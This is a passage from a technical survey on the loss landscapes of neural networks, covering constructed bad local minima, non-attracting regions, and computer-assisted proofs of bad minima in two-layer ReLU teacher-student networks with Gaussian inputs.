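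Petzka and Sminchisescu (2018), in *Non-attracting Regions of Local Minima in Deep and Wide Neural Networks*, used duplication to build bad minima in sigmoid networks of any width. They start with a single hidden neuron at a strict local minimum, on data that two neurons can fit exactly. Duplicating that neuron repeatedly, with λ between 0 and 1, gives a bad local minimum each time. But moving the last λ out of that range leaves the loss unchanged and leads to a saddle. They call such a set of minima a non-attracting region because, from some points arbitrarily close to it, a path along which the loss never increases leads to a lower loss.

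They also prove that in some wide networks every bad local minimum lies in such a region. The theorem requires squared loss, one output, a sigmoid-like activation function, and a hidden layer with more neurons than there are examples. The layers after the wide one must not get wider. In deep networks, duplicating a neuron in an early layer creates a local minimum only if a further condition holds, and they found that it more often creates a saddle.

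Ding, Li and Sun (2026), in *A Geometric Characterization of the Stationary Plateau for Two-Layer Neural Networks*, extended the classification to any number of copies, for smooth activation functions and squared loss. If all eigenvalues of H are positive, a point on the plateau is a local minimum exactly when every copy has a positive share of the original output weight. If all are negative, exactly one share must be positive and the others negative.

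Duplicating a neuron at a saddle produces only saddles, so this kind of widening never creates a bad minimum where there was none. Duplicating a neuron at a bad minimum usually produces some saddles, from which the loss can decrease. However, if the neuron's output does not respond to small changes in its input weights, every point on the resulting plateau is a local minimum. This classification covers only critical points that come from a narrower network, and a wide network can have others.

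### From a path to a search that finds it

Gradient descent may not follow a path even if the loss never rises along it. The one-neuron ReLU network has no bad valleys, yet gradient descent fails from five eighths of random starts. The path out begins with a change to v that leaves the loss the same, and gradient descent does not make such changes. Most of the paths in the proofs above contain such steps.

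An escapable region can even attract a search that starts outside it. Petzka and Sminchisescu illustrate non-attracting regions with the function x²(1 − y²). The points with x = 0 and y between −1 and 1 are local minima with value 0, and the exits are at y = 1 and y = −1, beyond which the function becomes negative. From (0.1, 0.5), gradient descent with very small steps ends at about (0, 0.503), only 0.003 closer to an exit that is half a unit away. The same happens from every nearby point.

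Petzka and Sminchisescu conclude that the shape of the loss alone is not enough to prove that gradient descent always reaches a global minimum in deep, fully connected networks. A proof must also use the starting weights, the noise in stochastic gradient descent, or properties of the data. Given enough time, noise can move the weights along a flat region until they reach an exit. A sensible random start is also very unlikely to lead to the minima that the paper constructs, in which all neurons in a layer have the same input weights.

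A search can also fail because the weights grow without limit. For sigmoid networks with at least two neurons in every hidden layer, and for almost every data set, the squared loss has a local minimum at infinity, which a search can approach but never reach. This minimum is bad unless a constant output is the best the network can do.

Venturi and colleagues come closest to a guarantee for random starts. They consider a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, one output and squared loss, and draw the input weights at random. If the width is at least roughly proportional to 1/ε, then with high probability there is a path from this start to within ε of the lowest loss any function could reach, and the loss never rises along it. The path changes only the output weights, and since the loss is convex in these, gradient descent on them alone would also succeed. Ordinary training changes the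 input weights too and may need fewer neurons, but Venturi and colleagues leave open how many fewer.

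## Bad local minima constructed by hand

The theorems on valleys and basins do not rule out flat bad minima, and researchers have built many explicit examples of bad minima, both flat and strict. One of the earliest examples uses only one neuron.

### One neuron with many minima

In *Exponentially many local minima for single neurons* (1996), Auer, Herbster and Warmuth studied a sigmoid neuron with squared loss, no offset and no output weight. They proved that with d inputs, some set of n examples gives the loss at least ⌊n/d⌋^d local minima, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With two inputs, ten examples can produce 25 local minima.

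A single sigmoid neuron can have bad local minima because the sigmoid φ flattens out. With one input, the loss on an example is (φ(wx) − y)², which hardly changes with w once wx is far from zero. Take the inputs 10 and 0.7, with desired outputs 0.55 and 0.25. The total loss has a minimum of 0.064 near w = 0.013 and a bad one of 0.30 near w = −1.57. At the bad minimum, the neuron outputs almost exactly 0 on the first example, so a small change in w does almost nothing to correct that error. Adding an example with a much larger input would change the shape of the loss only very close to w = 0, creating another minimum there and leaving the old ones in place. For d inputs, Auer and colleagues give each input its own n/d of the n examples, so the loss is a sum of functions of one weight each, and every combination of their minima is a local minimum.

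The construction requires a bounded loss and examples that the neuron cannot fit. If a sigmoid neuron is trained with cross-entropy instead of squared loss, its loss is convex, and if some weights fit every example exactly, every local minimum is global. Auer and colleagues left open whether natural data can produce exponentially many minima. According to *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2017), when a single neuron has many inputs, a random start can be overwhelmingly likely to land in the basin of a bad minimum.

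### Small data sets that trap a network

Constructing a bad local minimum was harder for a sigmoid network with a hidden layer. Świrszcz and colleagues found in 2016 that people disagreed about whether such a network could have one at finite weights. They built one for a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one sigmoid output, trained with cross-entropy loss on ten points. They first arranged the points by trial and error, then ran gradient descent on their positions, with the weights fixed, until the gradient with respect to the weights vanished.

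At the resulting minimum, the average loss is 0.578 and the network classifies four of the ten points correctly. Other weights give a loss of 0.382 and eight correct points. All nine eigenvalues of the Hessian are positive, so the minimum is strict, but the smallest is 0.0008. Ding and colleagues later built counterexamples with flat minima for sigmoid networks of any width.

For ReLU networks the traps are simpler. One of their examples has six points on a line and two hidden neurons:

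| Input | −1 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desired output | 5 | 0 | −1 | −3 | −4 | −5 |
| Output at the bad minimum | 4.33 | 1.33 | −1.67 | −3 | −4 | −5 |

Some choices of weights fit all six points exactly, but at the bad minimum the squared errors add up to 2.67. There, one neuron is active on all three points on the left, so the network can only fit a straight line to them, and it already fits the best one. In the exact solution this neuron is inactive at input 1, which creates the bend required to fit the points. A small change to the weights cannot switch the neuron off at input 1.

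Świrszcz and colleagues also measured how often training succeeds on four points in the plane. The points (1, 0) and (0.2, 0.6) belong to one class, and (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.2) to the other. Gradient descent from random starts solved the problem in 16% of runs with two ReLU neurons and in 86% with seven. Adam succeeded less often, in 7% and 69% of runs. The networks that failed were almost linear near the data.

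Their last result generalises the inactive neuron of the first section to ReLU networks of any depth. If every neuron in some layer is inactive on every example, the network gives the same output for every example, and this remains true after small changes to the weights. The point is a local minimum if that output equals the average desired output. The minimum is bad if the inputs are distinct, the desired outputs are not all equal, and the first layer has at least three neurons, because three ReLUs can produce a spike that corrects a single example.

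### Every example on one linear piece

Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2018), in *Small nonlinearities in activation functions create bad local minima in neural networks*, construct bad local minima for almost any data set while keeping the neurons active. They choose the offsets so that every neuron receives a positive input on every example. The network then computes a linear function plus a constant, even after any small change to the weights. If that function is the best linear fit to the data, no small change can lower the loss.

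Take three examples with inputs 0, 1 and 2 and desired outputs 0, 0 and 3. The best straight line is 1.5x − 0.5, and its squared errors add up to 1.5. The network has two hidden neurons:

f(x) = v₁max(0, w₁x + b₁) + v₂max(0, w₂x + b₂) + c.

The construction of Yun and colleagues gives w₁ = 1.5, b₁ = 0.5 and v₁ = 1 for one neuron; w₂ = 0, b₂ = 1 and v₂ = 0 for the other; and c = −1.

| Input | Desired output | Input to neuron 1 | Input to neuron 2 | Network output |
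|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 1 | 2.5 |

All the neuron inputs are at least 0.5, so they stay positive when the weights change slightly. The output remains a straight line, and no straight line has a total error below 1.5. The point is therefore a local minimum, and it is a bad one because 3·max(0, x − 1) fits the data exactly. Multiplying w₁ and b₁ by any positive number and dividing v₁ by it gives another local minimum with the same loss, so there are infinitely many.

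In general the network may be too small to fit the data exactly, so the proof has to find weights with a lower loss than the linear fit.

1. Sort the examples by their linear predictions, here −0.5, 1 and 2.5, and split them at a place where the errors on the left do not add up to zero. Splitting after the first example works, since its error is −0.5.
2. Use two neurons that face in opposite directions and switch at the split. With suitable offsets, they reproduce the linear predictions but shift all those on the left by −γ and all those on the right by γ.
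3. Choose the sign of γ that lowers the loss. In the example the total error is 1.5 + 2γ + 3γ², which falls to 1.17 at γ = −1/3.

If no such split exists, for instance because all the linear predictions are equal, Yun and colleagues first tilt the linear fit slightly to separate the predictions.

The theorem applies to networks with one hidden layer and squared loss under four conditions:

- There is one output, and no linear function plus a constant fits the data exactly.
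- All the inputs are different.
- The activation function has slope s₊ > 0 for positive numbers and a different slope s₋ ≥ 0 for negative ones.
- The hidden layer has at least two neurons.

The theorem sets no upper limit on width, so adding neurons does not remove these minima, even when the network has more neurons than examples. The slopes can also be nearly equal. With slopes 1 and 0.99, the weights in the table still give a local minimum with a total error of 1.5, and two neurons can still fit the three points exactly, with output weights of 300 and −297. If the slopes are exactly equal, the network is linear and the same point is a global minimum. The theorem is consistent with Laurent and von Brecht's result that leaky ReLU networks have no bad minima on linearly separable data, because that result concerns the hinge loss.

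### Smooth activation functions

The sigmoid has no linear piece, so Yun and colleagues give a separate counterexample for smooth activations. It uses two hidden neurons and the inputs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½), with desired outputs 0, 0 and 1. The third input is the midpoint of the other two, so the best linear fit outputs 1/3 for all three, and its squared errors add up to 2/3.

To reproduce this fit, give neuron i the same weight tᵢ on both inputs, an output weight vᵢ and no offset, with v₁φ(t₁) + v₂φ(t₂) = 1/3. Now let the two input weights of neuron 1 differ by a small amount a, and those of neuron 2 by b. Half the total squared error then rises by at least about

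¼(v₁φ′(t₁)a + v₂φ′(t₂)b)² + (1/12)(v₁φ″(t₁)a² + v₂φ″(t₂)b²).

The first term is the cost of tilting the output, and the second comes from bending it. The data require the middle output to rise above the other two, and a positive v·φ″ bends it the other way. The point is a local minimum if the sum is positive whenever a and b are not both zero, and if the derivatives of φ at t₁ and t₂ do not grow too fast. The following choices satisfy this:

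| Activation function | φ(t₁) and φ(t₂) | v₁ and v₂ |
|---|---|---|
| sigmoid | 1/4 and 1/4 | 2/3 and 2/3 |
| tanh, arctan | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1 and −1/3 |
| z² | 1 and 1 | 1/6 and 1/6 |
| ELU (z for positive z, eᶻ − 1 for negative z) | 1/3 and −1/3 | 2 and 1 |

Each of these networks can also fit the data exactly. For the sigmoid, one neuron can output 1/2 and 1/4 on the first two examples while the other outputs 1/4 and 1/8. The first neuron's output minus twice the second's is then zero on both examples but not on the third, where rescaling gives the desired output of 1. The entry for z² does not contradict the theorems on squared neurons, because those theorems keep the output weights fixed.

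This example uses a single data set, so it shows that bad minima are possible with smooth activations but not that they are typical. Yun and colleagues suspect that the problem would be worse for data a network cannot fit exactly.

### Deeper networks and other activation functions

In *Piecewise linear activations substantially shape the loss surfaces of neural networks*, He, Wang and Tao (2020) extended the linear-piece construction to any depth, several outputs and activation functions with any number of linear pieces. If a piece is short, they shrink and shift each layer's inputs until all fit inside it, and undo the scaling later. The loss must be continuously differentiable, with a derivative that is zero only where prediction and label agree. They assume that a linear model cannot fit the data, that the inputs are distinct and that every hidden layer is wider than the output. They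 also exclude activations such as |z|, whose slopes on either side of every bend sum to zero, but this exclusion is unnecessary if the layers are slightly wider.

He and colleagues also describe the loss inside a cell, where no neuron switches between linear pieces. For one hidden layer, a two-piece activation and a convex loss, every local minimum in a cell has the lowest loss in that cell. This is because the loss is convex in the products of input and output weights, as in Soudry and Carmon's proof. A local minimum inside a cell is therefore bad only if every point in the cell has a higher loss than the global minimum.

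*On the Omnipresence of Spurious Local Minima* (Christof and Kowalczyk, 2022) shows that bad local minima exist even if the activation function has only one straight segment and is curved elsewhere. The theorem covers continuous, non-polynomial activations and networks of any depth with one output and at least two neurons in each hidden layer. The data can be a finite set or a continuous distribution on a bounded region, as long as the target is not linear. In a network with 784 inputs, 100 hidden neurons and one output, which has 78,601 weights, the bad minima form a set of dimension at least 77,816. If the activation has a constant segment, as the ReLU does, there is another set of bad minima, of dimension at least 78,600, where the network does no better than a constant.

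They prove that these minima are bad by using the universal approximation theorem instead of an explicit calculation. The theorem states that sums of enough neurons can approximate any continuous function. For squared loss, one neuron in each layer can carry the best linear fit while another carries a small extra function to the output. If every such function were uncorrelated with the errors of the linear fit, every sum of them would be too. But some sum approximates the errors themselves, so at least one function is correlated with them, and adding a small multiple of it lowers the loss. In the three-point example, max(0, x − 1) is such a function.

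These results disprove the claim that every local minimum of a neural network is global. The claim fails for the ReLU, the leaky ReLU and many similar functions whenever the data are not linear, so no theorem can prove it for such networks without changing the network or the loss, or restricting the data or the weights. *Landscape analysis for shallow neural networks* (2026) proves that networks with a cubic activation, which Christof and Kowalczyk's theorem excludes, can have bad local minima even when the target is a straight line. At some of these minima, all the neurons' cubic curves are centred on the same input.

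### How bad the minima are and how often training meets them

The constructed minima have the same loss as the best linear fit, which can be nearly useless, as on the randomly labelled CIFAR10 images. Christof and Kowalczyk cite proofs that, for finite data and squared loss, the gap to the global minimum can be arbitrarily large, and that adding a penalty on the weights does not in general remove such minima.

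Some of these minima are easy to leave along a flat path. In the three-point example, neuron 2 has output weight 0, so its input weights can change to w₂ = 1 and b₂ = −1 without affecting the loss. Raising v₂ to 0.5 then lowers the total error from 1.5 to 1.25. But the gradient at the minimum is zero, so gradient descent does not start along this path.

The cell that contains the constructed minimum is also a small part of weight space in wide networks. If the weights and offsets in the three-point example are drawn from a standard normal distribution, a neuron is active on all three inputs with probability 0.32. In a network with two neurons, both are active on all three inputs in about 10% of random starts. With ten neurons, all ten are active on all three inputs in about one start in 80,000. Training can still enter the cell later, and other cells may also contain bad minima.

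Liu (2020), in *Understanding Global Loss Landscape of One-hidden-layer ReLU Networks, Part 2*, tested for such minima on MNIST and CIFAR10, using linear programming to decide whether a cell contains a genuine local minimum. Once some neurons were active, almost no part of weight space had a bad differentiable minimum, and gradient descent did not get trapped in the cells where it started. This is compatible with the theorem of Yun and colleagues, which proves that bad minima exist but not that they occupy much of the space. The section on trained networks describes other researchers' attempts to steer practical networks into constructed minima.

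However, missing the global minimum can be the normal outcome of training. *Non-convergence to global minimizers for Adam and stochastic gradient descent optimization* (Jentzen and Riekert, 2024) proves that the probability of reaching the global minimum tends to zero as the width grows, for both stochastic gradient descent and Adam. The result covers ReLU networks with one hidden layer and squared population loss, on targets that the network cannot represent exactly. Near the lowest loss, every neuron must be active on some inputs, but a wide, randomly initialized network almost always has a neuron that is active on none, and training cannot activate it. For example, with one input between 0 and 1 and standard normal weights, each neuron starts inactive with probability 3/8, so a network of ten neurons has at least one inactive neuron in 99% of starts. Jentzen and Riekert stress that training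 may still end at local minima whose loss approaches the lowest value as the width grows.

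## Two-layer ReLU networks with Gaussian inputs

Many of the constructions in the previous section keep every training example on one linear piece of the activation function. This is impossible when the inputs are Gaussian and the neurons have no offsets, because each ReLU neuron with non-zero weights is then active on exactly half of all inputs. If a network of the same form also generates the desired outputs, the trained network can match them exactly. In 2017 several researchers hoped that these conditions would rule out bad local minima. They proved this for some small cases, but a computer-assisted proof then showed that bad minima appear with six neurons.

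### The loss in terms of lengths and angles

The teacher has k ReLU neurons with weight vectors v₁, …, v_k, and the student has m neurons with weight vectors w₁, …, w_m. Each network outputs the sum of its neurons, so all output weights are fixed at 1. The input coordinates are independent standard normal variables. The loss F is half the expected squared difference between the two outputs. Its minimum is 0 whenever m is at least k, because the student's weight vectors can then match the teacher's, with any spare ones set to zero.

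Expanding the square turns F into averages of products of two ReLUs. The normal distribution is the same in every direction, so each average depends only on the lengths of the two weight vectors and the angle θ between them. Cho and Saul published the formula in 2009:

g(w, v) = (‖w‖‖v‖ / 2π) · (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ).

The loss is then

F = ½ Σᵢⱼ g(wᵢ, wⱼ) − Σᵢⱼ g(wᵢ, vⱼ) + ½ Σᵢⱼ g(vᵢ, vⱼ).

For two vectors of length 1, g is ½ if they point the same way and about 0.16 if they are perpendicular. It is 0 if they point in opposite directions, because opposite neurons are never active on the same input.

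The formula settles the case of one neuron in each network. If the teacher's vector has length 1 and the student's has length r, the loss is

r²/4 − (r/2π)(sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ) + 1/4.

The expression in brackets falls steadily from π to 0 as the angle grows from 0 to 180 degrees, so turning the student towards the teacher always lowers the loss. At angle 0 the loss is (r − 1)²/4, which is lowest at r = 1. The origin is not a local minimum, because a short vector at any angle below 180 degrees has a lower loss. The only local minimum is therefore the global one, at angle 0 and r = 1.

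### Positive results and their limits

Tian (2017) analyzed gradient descent on this loss in *An Analytical Formula of Population Gradient for two-layered ReLU network*. For one neuron and a small random start, the paper proves that the student converges to the teacher with probability at least (1 − ε)/2, where a smaller ε requires a smaller start. The factor of one half appears because a tiny random vector points to the teacher's side of the origin half of the time. This factor is a limit of the proof, since the formula above shows that gradient descent with very small steps reaches the teacher from every start that does not point exactly away from it.

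Tian's results for more neurons are weaker. With two neurons in each network, there is a saddle where both student vectors point halfway between the teacher's vectors. If the teacher's vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, the lengths of the student's vectors add up to 1.51 at this saddle, and the loss is 0.089. Tian also showed, assuming an inequality checked only numerically, that no critical point has two distinct student vectors both in the wedge between the teacher's vectors, or both outside the wedge but in its plane. This leaves open the case of one vector inside and one outside. For larger networks with perpendicular teacher vectors, Tian proved that training from a perfectly symmetric start converges to a saddle, and that after a particular tiny change to that start, it converges to the teacher.

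Brutzkus and Globerson (2017), in *Globally Optimal Gradient Descent for a ConvNet with Gaussian Inputs*, studied a convolutional network, which is closer to practice. It applies one filter w to k non-overlapping patches of the input, passes each result through a ReLU and averages the outputs. Training even this network is NP-complete for arbitrary data. Their proof, like Blum and Rivest's, uses a variant of set splitting. It copies each example into every patch, at a different position in each, so that one long filter acts as k separate neurons.

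With Gaussian inputs the same network is easy to train. Since the patches do not overlap, the weight vectors that read different patches are perpendicular, and their terms in the loss depend only on the filter's length. The angle between w and the teacher's filter w* enters only through neurons that read the same patch, and the loss falls as this angle shrinks, just as it does for one neuron. The formula also gives a saddle point opposite the teacher's filter, at

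w = −((k − 1)/(k + π − 1)) · w*.

Near this saddle the loss falls only with the cube of the angle, so second-order information does not reveal a direction of descent. Brutzkus and Globerson proved that gradient descent nevertheless reaches the global minimum in polynomial time with high probability. The result applies to the population loss and requires that the patches not overlap. They showed that overlapping patches can create bad local minima even with Gaussian inputs, although restarting gradient descent several times overcame them in experiments.

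Training the output weights as well is enough to create a bad minimum without any overlap. Du, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Gradient Descent Learns One-hidden-layer CNN*, replaced the average with a weighted sum and trained the weights a = (a₁, …, a_k) together with the filter. If both filters have length 1 and the teacher's output weights are a*, the angle affects the loss only through the term

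−(a·a*)(sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)/2π.

The student's filter turns towards the teacher's when a·a*, the dot product of their output weights, is positive, and away from it when a·a* is negative. With two patches and a* = (1, −1), the student has a bad local minimum where its filter points in the opposite direction to the teacher's and its output weights are (−0.47, 0.47). The loss there is 0.27, compared with 0.34 for a network that outputs only zeros.

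Du and colleagues proved that gradient descent from a random start finds the teacher with probability at least 1/4, but that it can also end at the bad minimum with a probability that does not shrink to zero. Restarting makes failure unlikely, since ten independent runs that each succeed with probability 1/4 all fail only about 6% of the time. They used weight normalisation, which trains the length and direction of the filter separately.

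Wu, Luo and Lee's 2018 workshop paper, *No Spurious Local Minima in a Two Hidden Unit ReLU Network*, proved that every local minimum is global for two separate neurons when both of the student's weight vectors are constrained to length 1.

Ge, Lee and Ma (2017), in *Learning One-hidden-layer Neural Networks with Landscape Design*, replaced the squared loss instead of restricting the network. For Gaussian inputs and weight vectors of length 1, the squared loss splits into a series of terms. One term compares the sum of the student's weight vectors with the sum of the teacher's, another compares the sums of the matrices wwᵀ, and later terms compare similar arrays with more indices. Minimising the squared loss therefore means solving many matching problems at once. Every local minimum of their new loss is global and recovers the teacher. The new loss and its gradient can be estimated from samples,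 so stochastic gradient descent can minimise it.

This theorem allows many neurons, but it requires the teacher to have non-negative output weights, linearly independent weight vectors, and no more neurons than inputs. It also does not cover the ordinary squared loss, and Ge and colleagues had observed that gradient methods can fail on that loss.

### A bad minimum proved by computer

*Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, by Itay Safran and Ohad Shamir (2017, published at a conference in 2018), proves that the ordinary loss does have bad local minima. The theorem assumes that the teacher's vectors are perpendicular and have length 1. If student and teacher have the same number of neurons, the loss has a bad local minimum whenever that number is from 6 to 20. If the student has one more neuron than the teacher, the loss has a bad local minimum when the teacher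 has 8 neurons or from 10 to 19.

Safran and Shamir could not solve by hand for the points where the gradient is zero, and gradient descent on a computer never reaches such a point exactly. They therefore proved that an exact local minimum lies close to the point where gradient descent stopped.

1. Run gradient descent until the gradient is tiny and the loss is clearly above zero.
2. Establish three bounds. The gradient has length at most ε, the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian is at least λ, which must be positive, and the third derivative in any direction is at most B in a region around the point.
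3. By Taylor's theorem, the loss at distance t from the point, in any direction, is at least F − εt + λt²/2 − Bt³/6, where F is the loss at the point itself. If 9λ² is at least 25Bε, this is above F at a certain small distance r. For tiny ε, r is about 2.1ε/λ.
4. The loss is therefore higher everywhere on the sphere of radius r than at its centre. The lowest point in the ball must lie inside the sphere, which makes it a local minimum.
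5. Bound how much the loss can change within the ball. If it cannot fall to 0, the local minimum is bad.

The smallest example has six neurons in each network. The smallest Hessian eigenvalue is at least 0.0047, and Safran and Shamir's formula for the third derivative gives a B of about 59. The condition in step 3 then holds if the gradient norm is below roughly 10⁻⁷. Gradient descent ran until the gradient norm for each neuron was at most 10⁻⁹, so the condition is met. A true local minimum therefore lies within 1.12 × 10⁻⁷ of the computed point, and its loss is at least 0.02508.

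Ordinary computer arithmetic rounds its results, so it cannot prove such bounds. Safran and Shamir therefore used software that calculates with a guaranteed number of digits. The hardest quantity to bound is the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian. They computed approximate eigenvalues and eigenvectors in ordinary arithmetic, multiplied these back into a matrix, and used guaranteed arithmetic to bound that matrix's distance from the true Hessian. They also bounded the error from the computed eigenvectors not being exactly perpendicular. By Weyl's inequality, each computed eigenvalue is off by at most the sum of these errors.

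The third-derivative bound depends on the size of the region, and the radius r depends on the bound. To avoid this circularity, they chose a region first, computed the bound there, and then checked that the ball of radius r fit inside the region. Verifying one candidate took from under a minute to a few hours.

The result also holds when there are more inputs than teacher neurons, because adding input coordinates with zero weight preserves the minimum. In high dimensions, random vectors are nearly perpendicular and have nearly equal lengths, so almost every random teacher with the same number of neurons gives a slightly altered version of the same landscape. Since the loss is higher all around the minimum, a small enough change to the landscape cannot remove it. For the same reason, the empirical loss also has such a minimum if the training set is large enough.

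### What the student gets wrong

The weights at the six-neuron minimum have a simple pattern. The teacher's vectors are the six coordinate axes.

| Student neuron | Weight on the first input | Weight on its own input | Weight on each other input |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron | −0.60 | – | 0.22 |
| Each of the other five | 0.31 | 0.99 | −0.05 |

Five neurons nearly match their teacher neurons. The sixth should point along the first axis but points roughly the opposite way, and the other five tilt towards the first axis to compensate.

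The identity max(0, z) = |z|/2 + z/2, from the section on residual networks, helps explain why this arrangement is stable. The even part |z| is the same for a direction and its opposite, so the backward neuron still produces much of the output it should. Its linear part is wrong, but the other neurons correct it, so that the six weight vectors add up to (0.94, 1.01, 1.01, 1.01, 1.01, 1.01), close to the teacher's total of (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1). If the backward neuron began to turn round, it would disturb this balance.

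At the bad minimum, the student still explains most of the variance in the teacher's output. That variance is 0.341k, because the teacher's k neurons respond to independent inputs and each contributes 0.341. With six neurons, the student leaves about 2.5% of the variance unexplained. With 20 neurons, the average loss at the bad minima is higher, at 0.033, but only about 1% of the variance is unexplained.

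### How often training gets stuck

To see whether these minima matter for training, Safran and Shamir ran gradient descent from 1,000 random starts for each combination of widths up to 20. With five neurons or fewer in both networks, the student always reached the global minimum. In larger networks, they verified that nearly all of the high-loss points gradient descent reached were close to bad minima.

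In 2026, Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli repeated the test in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, with 10,000 starts for each pair of widths. They solved equations for the average course of training instead of training networks. The table gives the percentage of runs in each study that ended at a bad local minimum.

| Teacher neurons | Equal width, 1,000 runs | Equal width, 10,000 runs | One extra neuron, 1,000 runs | One extra neuron, 10,000 runs |
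|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0 | – |
| 8 | 12.6 | 13.2 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 34.6 | 33.3 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| 15 | 80.3 | 78.0 | 10.1 | 18.1 |
| 17 | 89.7 | 86.8 | 20.9 | 36.9 |
| 19 | 93.4 | 92.5 | 49.1 | 51.5 |
| 20 | 94.0 | 94.8 | – | – |

The two studies agree closely at equal widths. With one extra neuron, their results at some sizes differ by more than chance would explain, most clearly for the teacher with 17 neurons. Both show that one extra neuron helps a great deal, but less as the teacher grows.

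None of Safran and Shamir's runs ended at a bad minimum when the student had at least two more neurons than the teacher, for students of up to 20 neurons. Bad minima may still exist at these sizes, but if so, they are rare or hard to reach. Safran and Shamir concluded that any theorem ruling out bad minima in this setting must assume a student wider than the teacher.

### Symmetry

The regular pattern in the six-neuron example is typical. Arjevani and Field (2019), in *On the Principle of Least Symmetry Breaking in Shallow ReLU Models*, explain it through the symmetry of the problem. When the teacher's vectors are the coordinate axes, renumbering the neurons and the inputs in the same way leaves the teacher unchanged. All 720 such renumberings of six neurons also leave the global minimum unchanged, while the bad minimum is unchanged under the 120 that keep the first neuron and the first input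 in place. Arjevani and Field found that the bad minima reached by stochastic gradient descent lose as little of the teacher's symmetry as possible.

This symmetry makes the minima much easier to study. The six-neuron student has 36 weights, but any set of weights with the symmetry of the bad minimum contains only five different numbers. The count stays at five for a network of any size with one misaligned neuron, which makes it possible to follow the same kind of minimum as the network grows. *Analytic Study of Families of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) uses this to study networks in which both layers are trained, and reports that when the teacher has less symmetry, the symmetry of the bad minima changes too.

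Experiments with gradient descent can miss bad minima. *Hidden Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2023) compares two infinite families of critical points that this approach had found. Gradient methods reach bad minima in one family but not in the other, whose minima the paper calls hidden. All hidden minima are bad, and the paper attributes the difference to training methods being biased towards minima with lower loss. The percentages in the table therefore measure how often training ends at a bad minimum, not how many bad minima exist.

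### What an extra neuron changes

Safran, Yehudai and Shamir (2020), in *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape*, asked why one or two extra neurons help so much. They first found that extra neurons make the landscape around the global minima worse by the usual measures. When the student and teacher have the same number of neurons, the global minima are isolated points, one for each way of matching student neurons to teacher neurons. Every Hessian eigenvalue at these points is at least 1/4 − 1/(2π), or about 0.09, so the loss is convex nearby and gradient descent converges if it starts close enough.

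With extra neurons, several student neurons can share one teacher neuron in any proportion, so the global minima form connected sets. The loss is then not convex in any neighbourhood of a global minimum where it is differentiable. It also fails a weaker condition often used to prove fast convergence, that the squared gradient norm is at least a fixed positive multiple of the loss. However, the loss still curves upwards in most directions away from a global minimum. Safran and colleagues proved that, in a simplified model with this property, gradient descent with a little added noise converges if it starts close enough to a global minimum.

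The improvement comes from the bad minima. The proof splits one neuron with weights w into two copies, with weights αw and (1 − α)w for some α between 0 and 1. This leaves the output unchanged and gives a critical point of the wider network, as in the section on bad valleys and basins. Now move one copy by a small vector u and the other by −u. Their sum barely changes, and the loss changes by about

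uᵀH′u / (2α(1 − α)).

Here H′ is the Hessian for the original neuron minus ½ times the identity matrix. The subtracted term comes from the neuron's own output, and its factor is ½ because the neuron is active on half of the inputs. This term can make the original point a minimum even when H′ has a negative eigenvalue, but it cancels when the two copies of the neuron move in opposite directions. If H′ has a negative eigenvalue, the loss therefore decreases along one of these directions, and splitting the neuron turns the minimum into a saddle.

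Safran and colleagues proved that every bad minimum has at least one neuron with this property if the student is no wider than the teacher and the lengths of the student's weight vectors add up to at most k. They could not prove that every bad minimum meets the length condition, though the six-neuron example does, with a total of 5.98. They also ran gradient descent from 500 random starts for each width from 6 to 100, and from 100 starts with very large weights. Every local minimum they found met the length condition. At each bad one, H′ had a negative eigenvalue for every neuron, so splitting any neuron would turn the minimum into a saddle.

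The theorem covers only critical points that come from a narrower network. A wider student may have new bad minima that do not arise from splitting, and the runs with one extra neuron show that bad minima of some kind exist. *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2022) studies how bad minima disappear, using Arjevani and Field's symmetry tools.

### Families of bad minima

Huang and colleagues describe which bad minima remain. They replace the weights with overlaps, which are the inner products between pairs of student vectors and between student and teacher vectors. For Gaussian inputs, the loss and the path of gradient descent with very small steps depend only on these overlaps. The equations for a critical point are exact and do not involve the number of inputs.

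In their simulations, training ended at a few loss levels, with almost nothing in between. Each level corresponds to a number of student neurons that are "anti-aligned", meaning they point away from their teacher neurons. The six-neuron example has one. As in that example, the aligned neurons adjust to offset the error, which keeps the anti-aligned neurons from turning round. As the number of anti-aligned neurons grows, the aligned neurons have to compensate more, until the arrangement becomes unstable.

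The table shows where 10,000 runs ended for a teacher with 17 neurons. The remaining runs are not in any of the listed groups.

| Anti-aligned neurons | Student width 17 | Student width 18 | Student width 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (global minimum) | 13.09% | 59.29% | 99.63% |
| 1 | 27.52% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 29.05% | 2.10% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 18.94% | 10.83% | 0.31% |
| 4 | 7.55% | 8.99% | 0% |

One extra neuron removes the family with a single anti-aligned neuron, but the families with two or more survive. Huang and colleagues say that in these surviving minima the extra neuron has weights of its own and interacts with the others, so they are not old minima with an inactive neuron added, and an argument based on splitting neurons cannot find them. When they took bad minima of the equal-width network, added an inactive neuron and disturbed the weights slightly, training moved away from the old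 minimum, whereas it returned there without the extra neuron.

Huang and colleagues derive their classification by dividing the student's neurons into an anti-aligned and an aligned group and assuming that all neurons in a group have the same pattern of overlaps. This reduces the problem to 11 equations when the widths are equal. The predicted loss levels match the simulations, which supports the assumption, but the classification would not include a bad minimum with a less regular form. They also found no stable solution with one anti-aligned neuron in the wider student, but did not prove that none exists.

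The success rate at width 19 is less certain than the table suggests. A second table in the same paper, which compares training methods, gives 13.25%, 64.18% and 77.50% for ordinary gradient descent at the same three widths, also from 10,000 starts. The two tables are close at width 17 but 22 percentage points apart at width 19. The first table's higher figure fits better with Safran and Shamir's runs, none of which got stuck at this size. It is also close to the 99.48% that the second table gives when the output weights are also trained.

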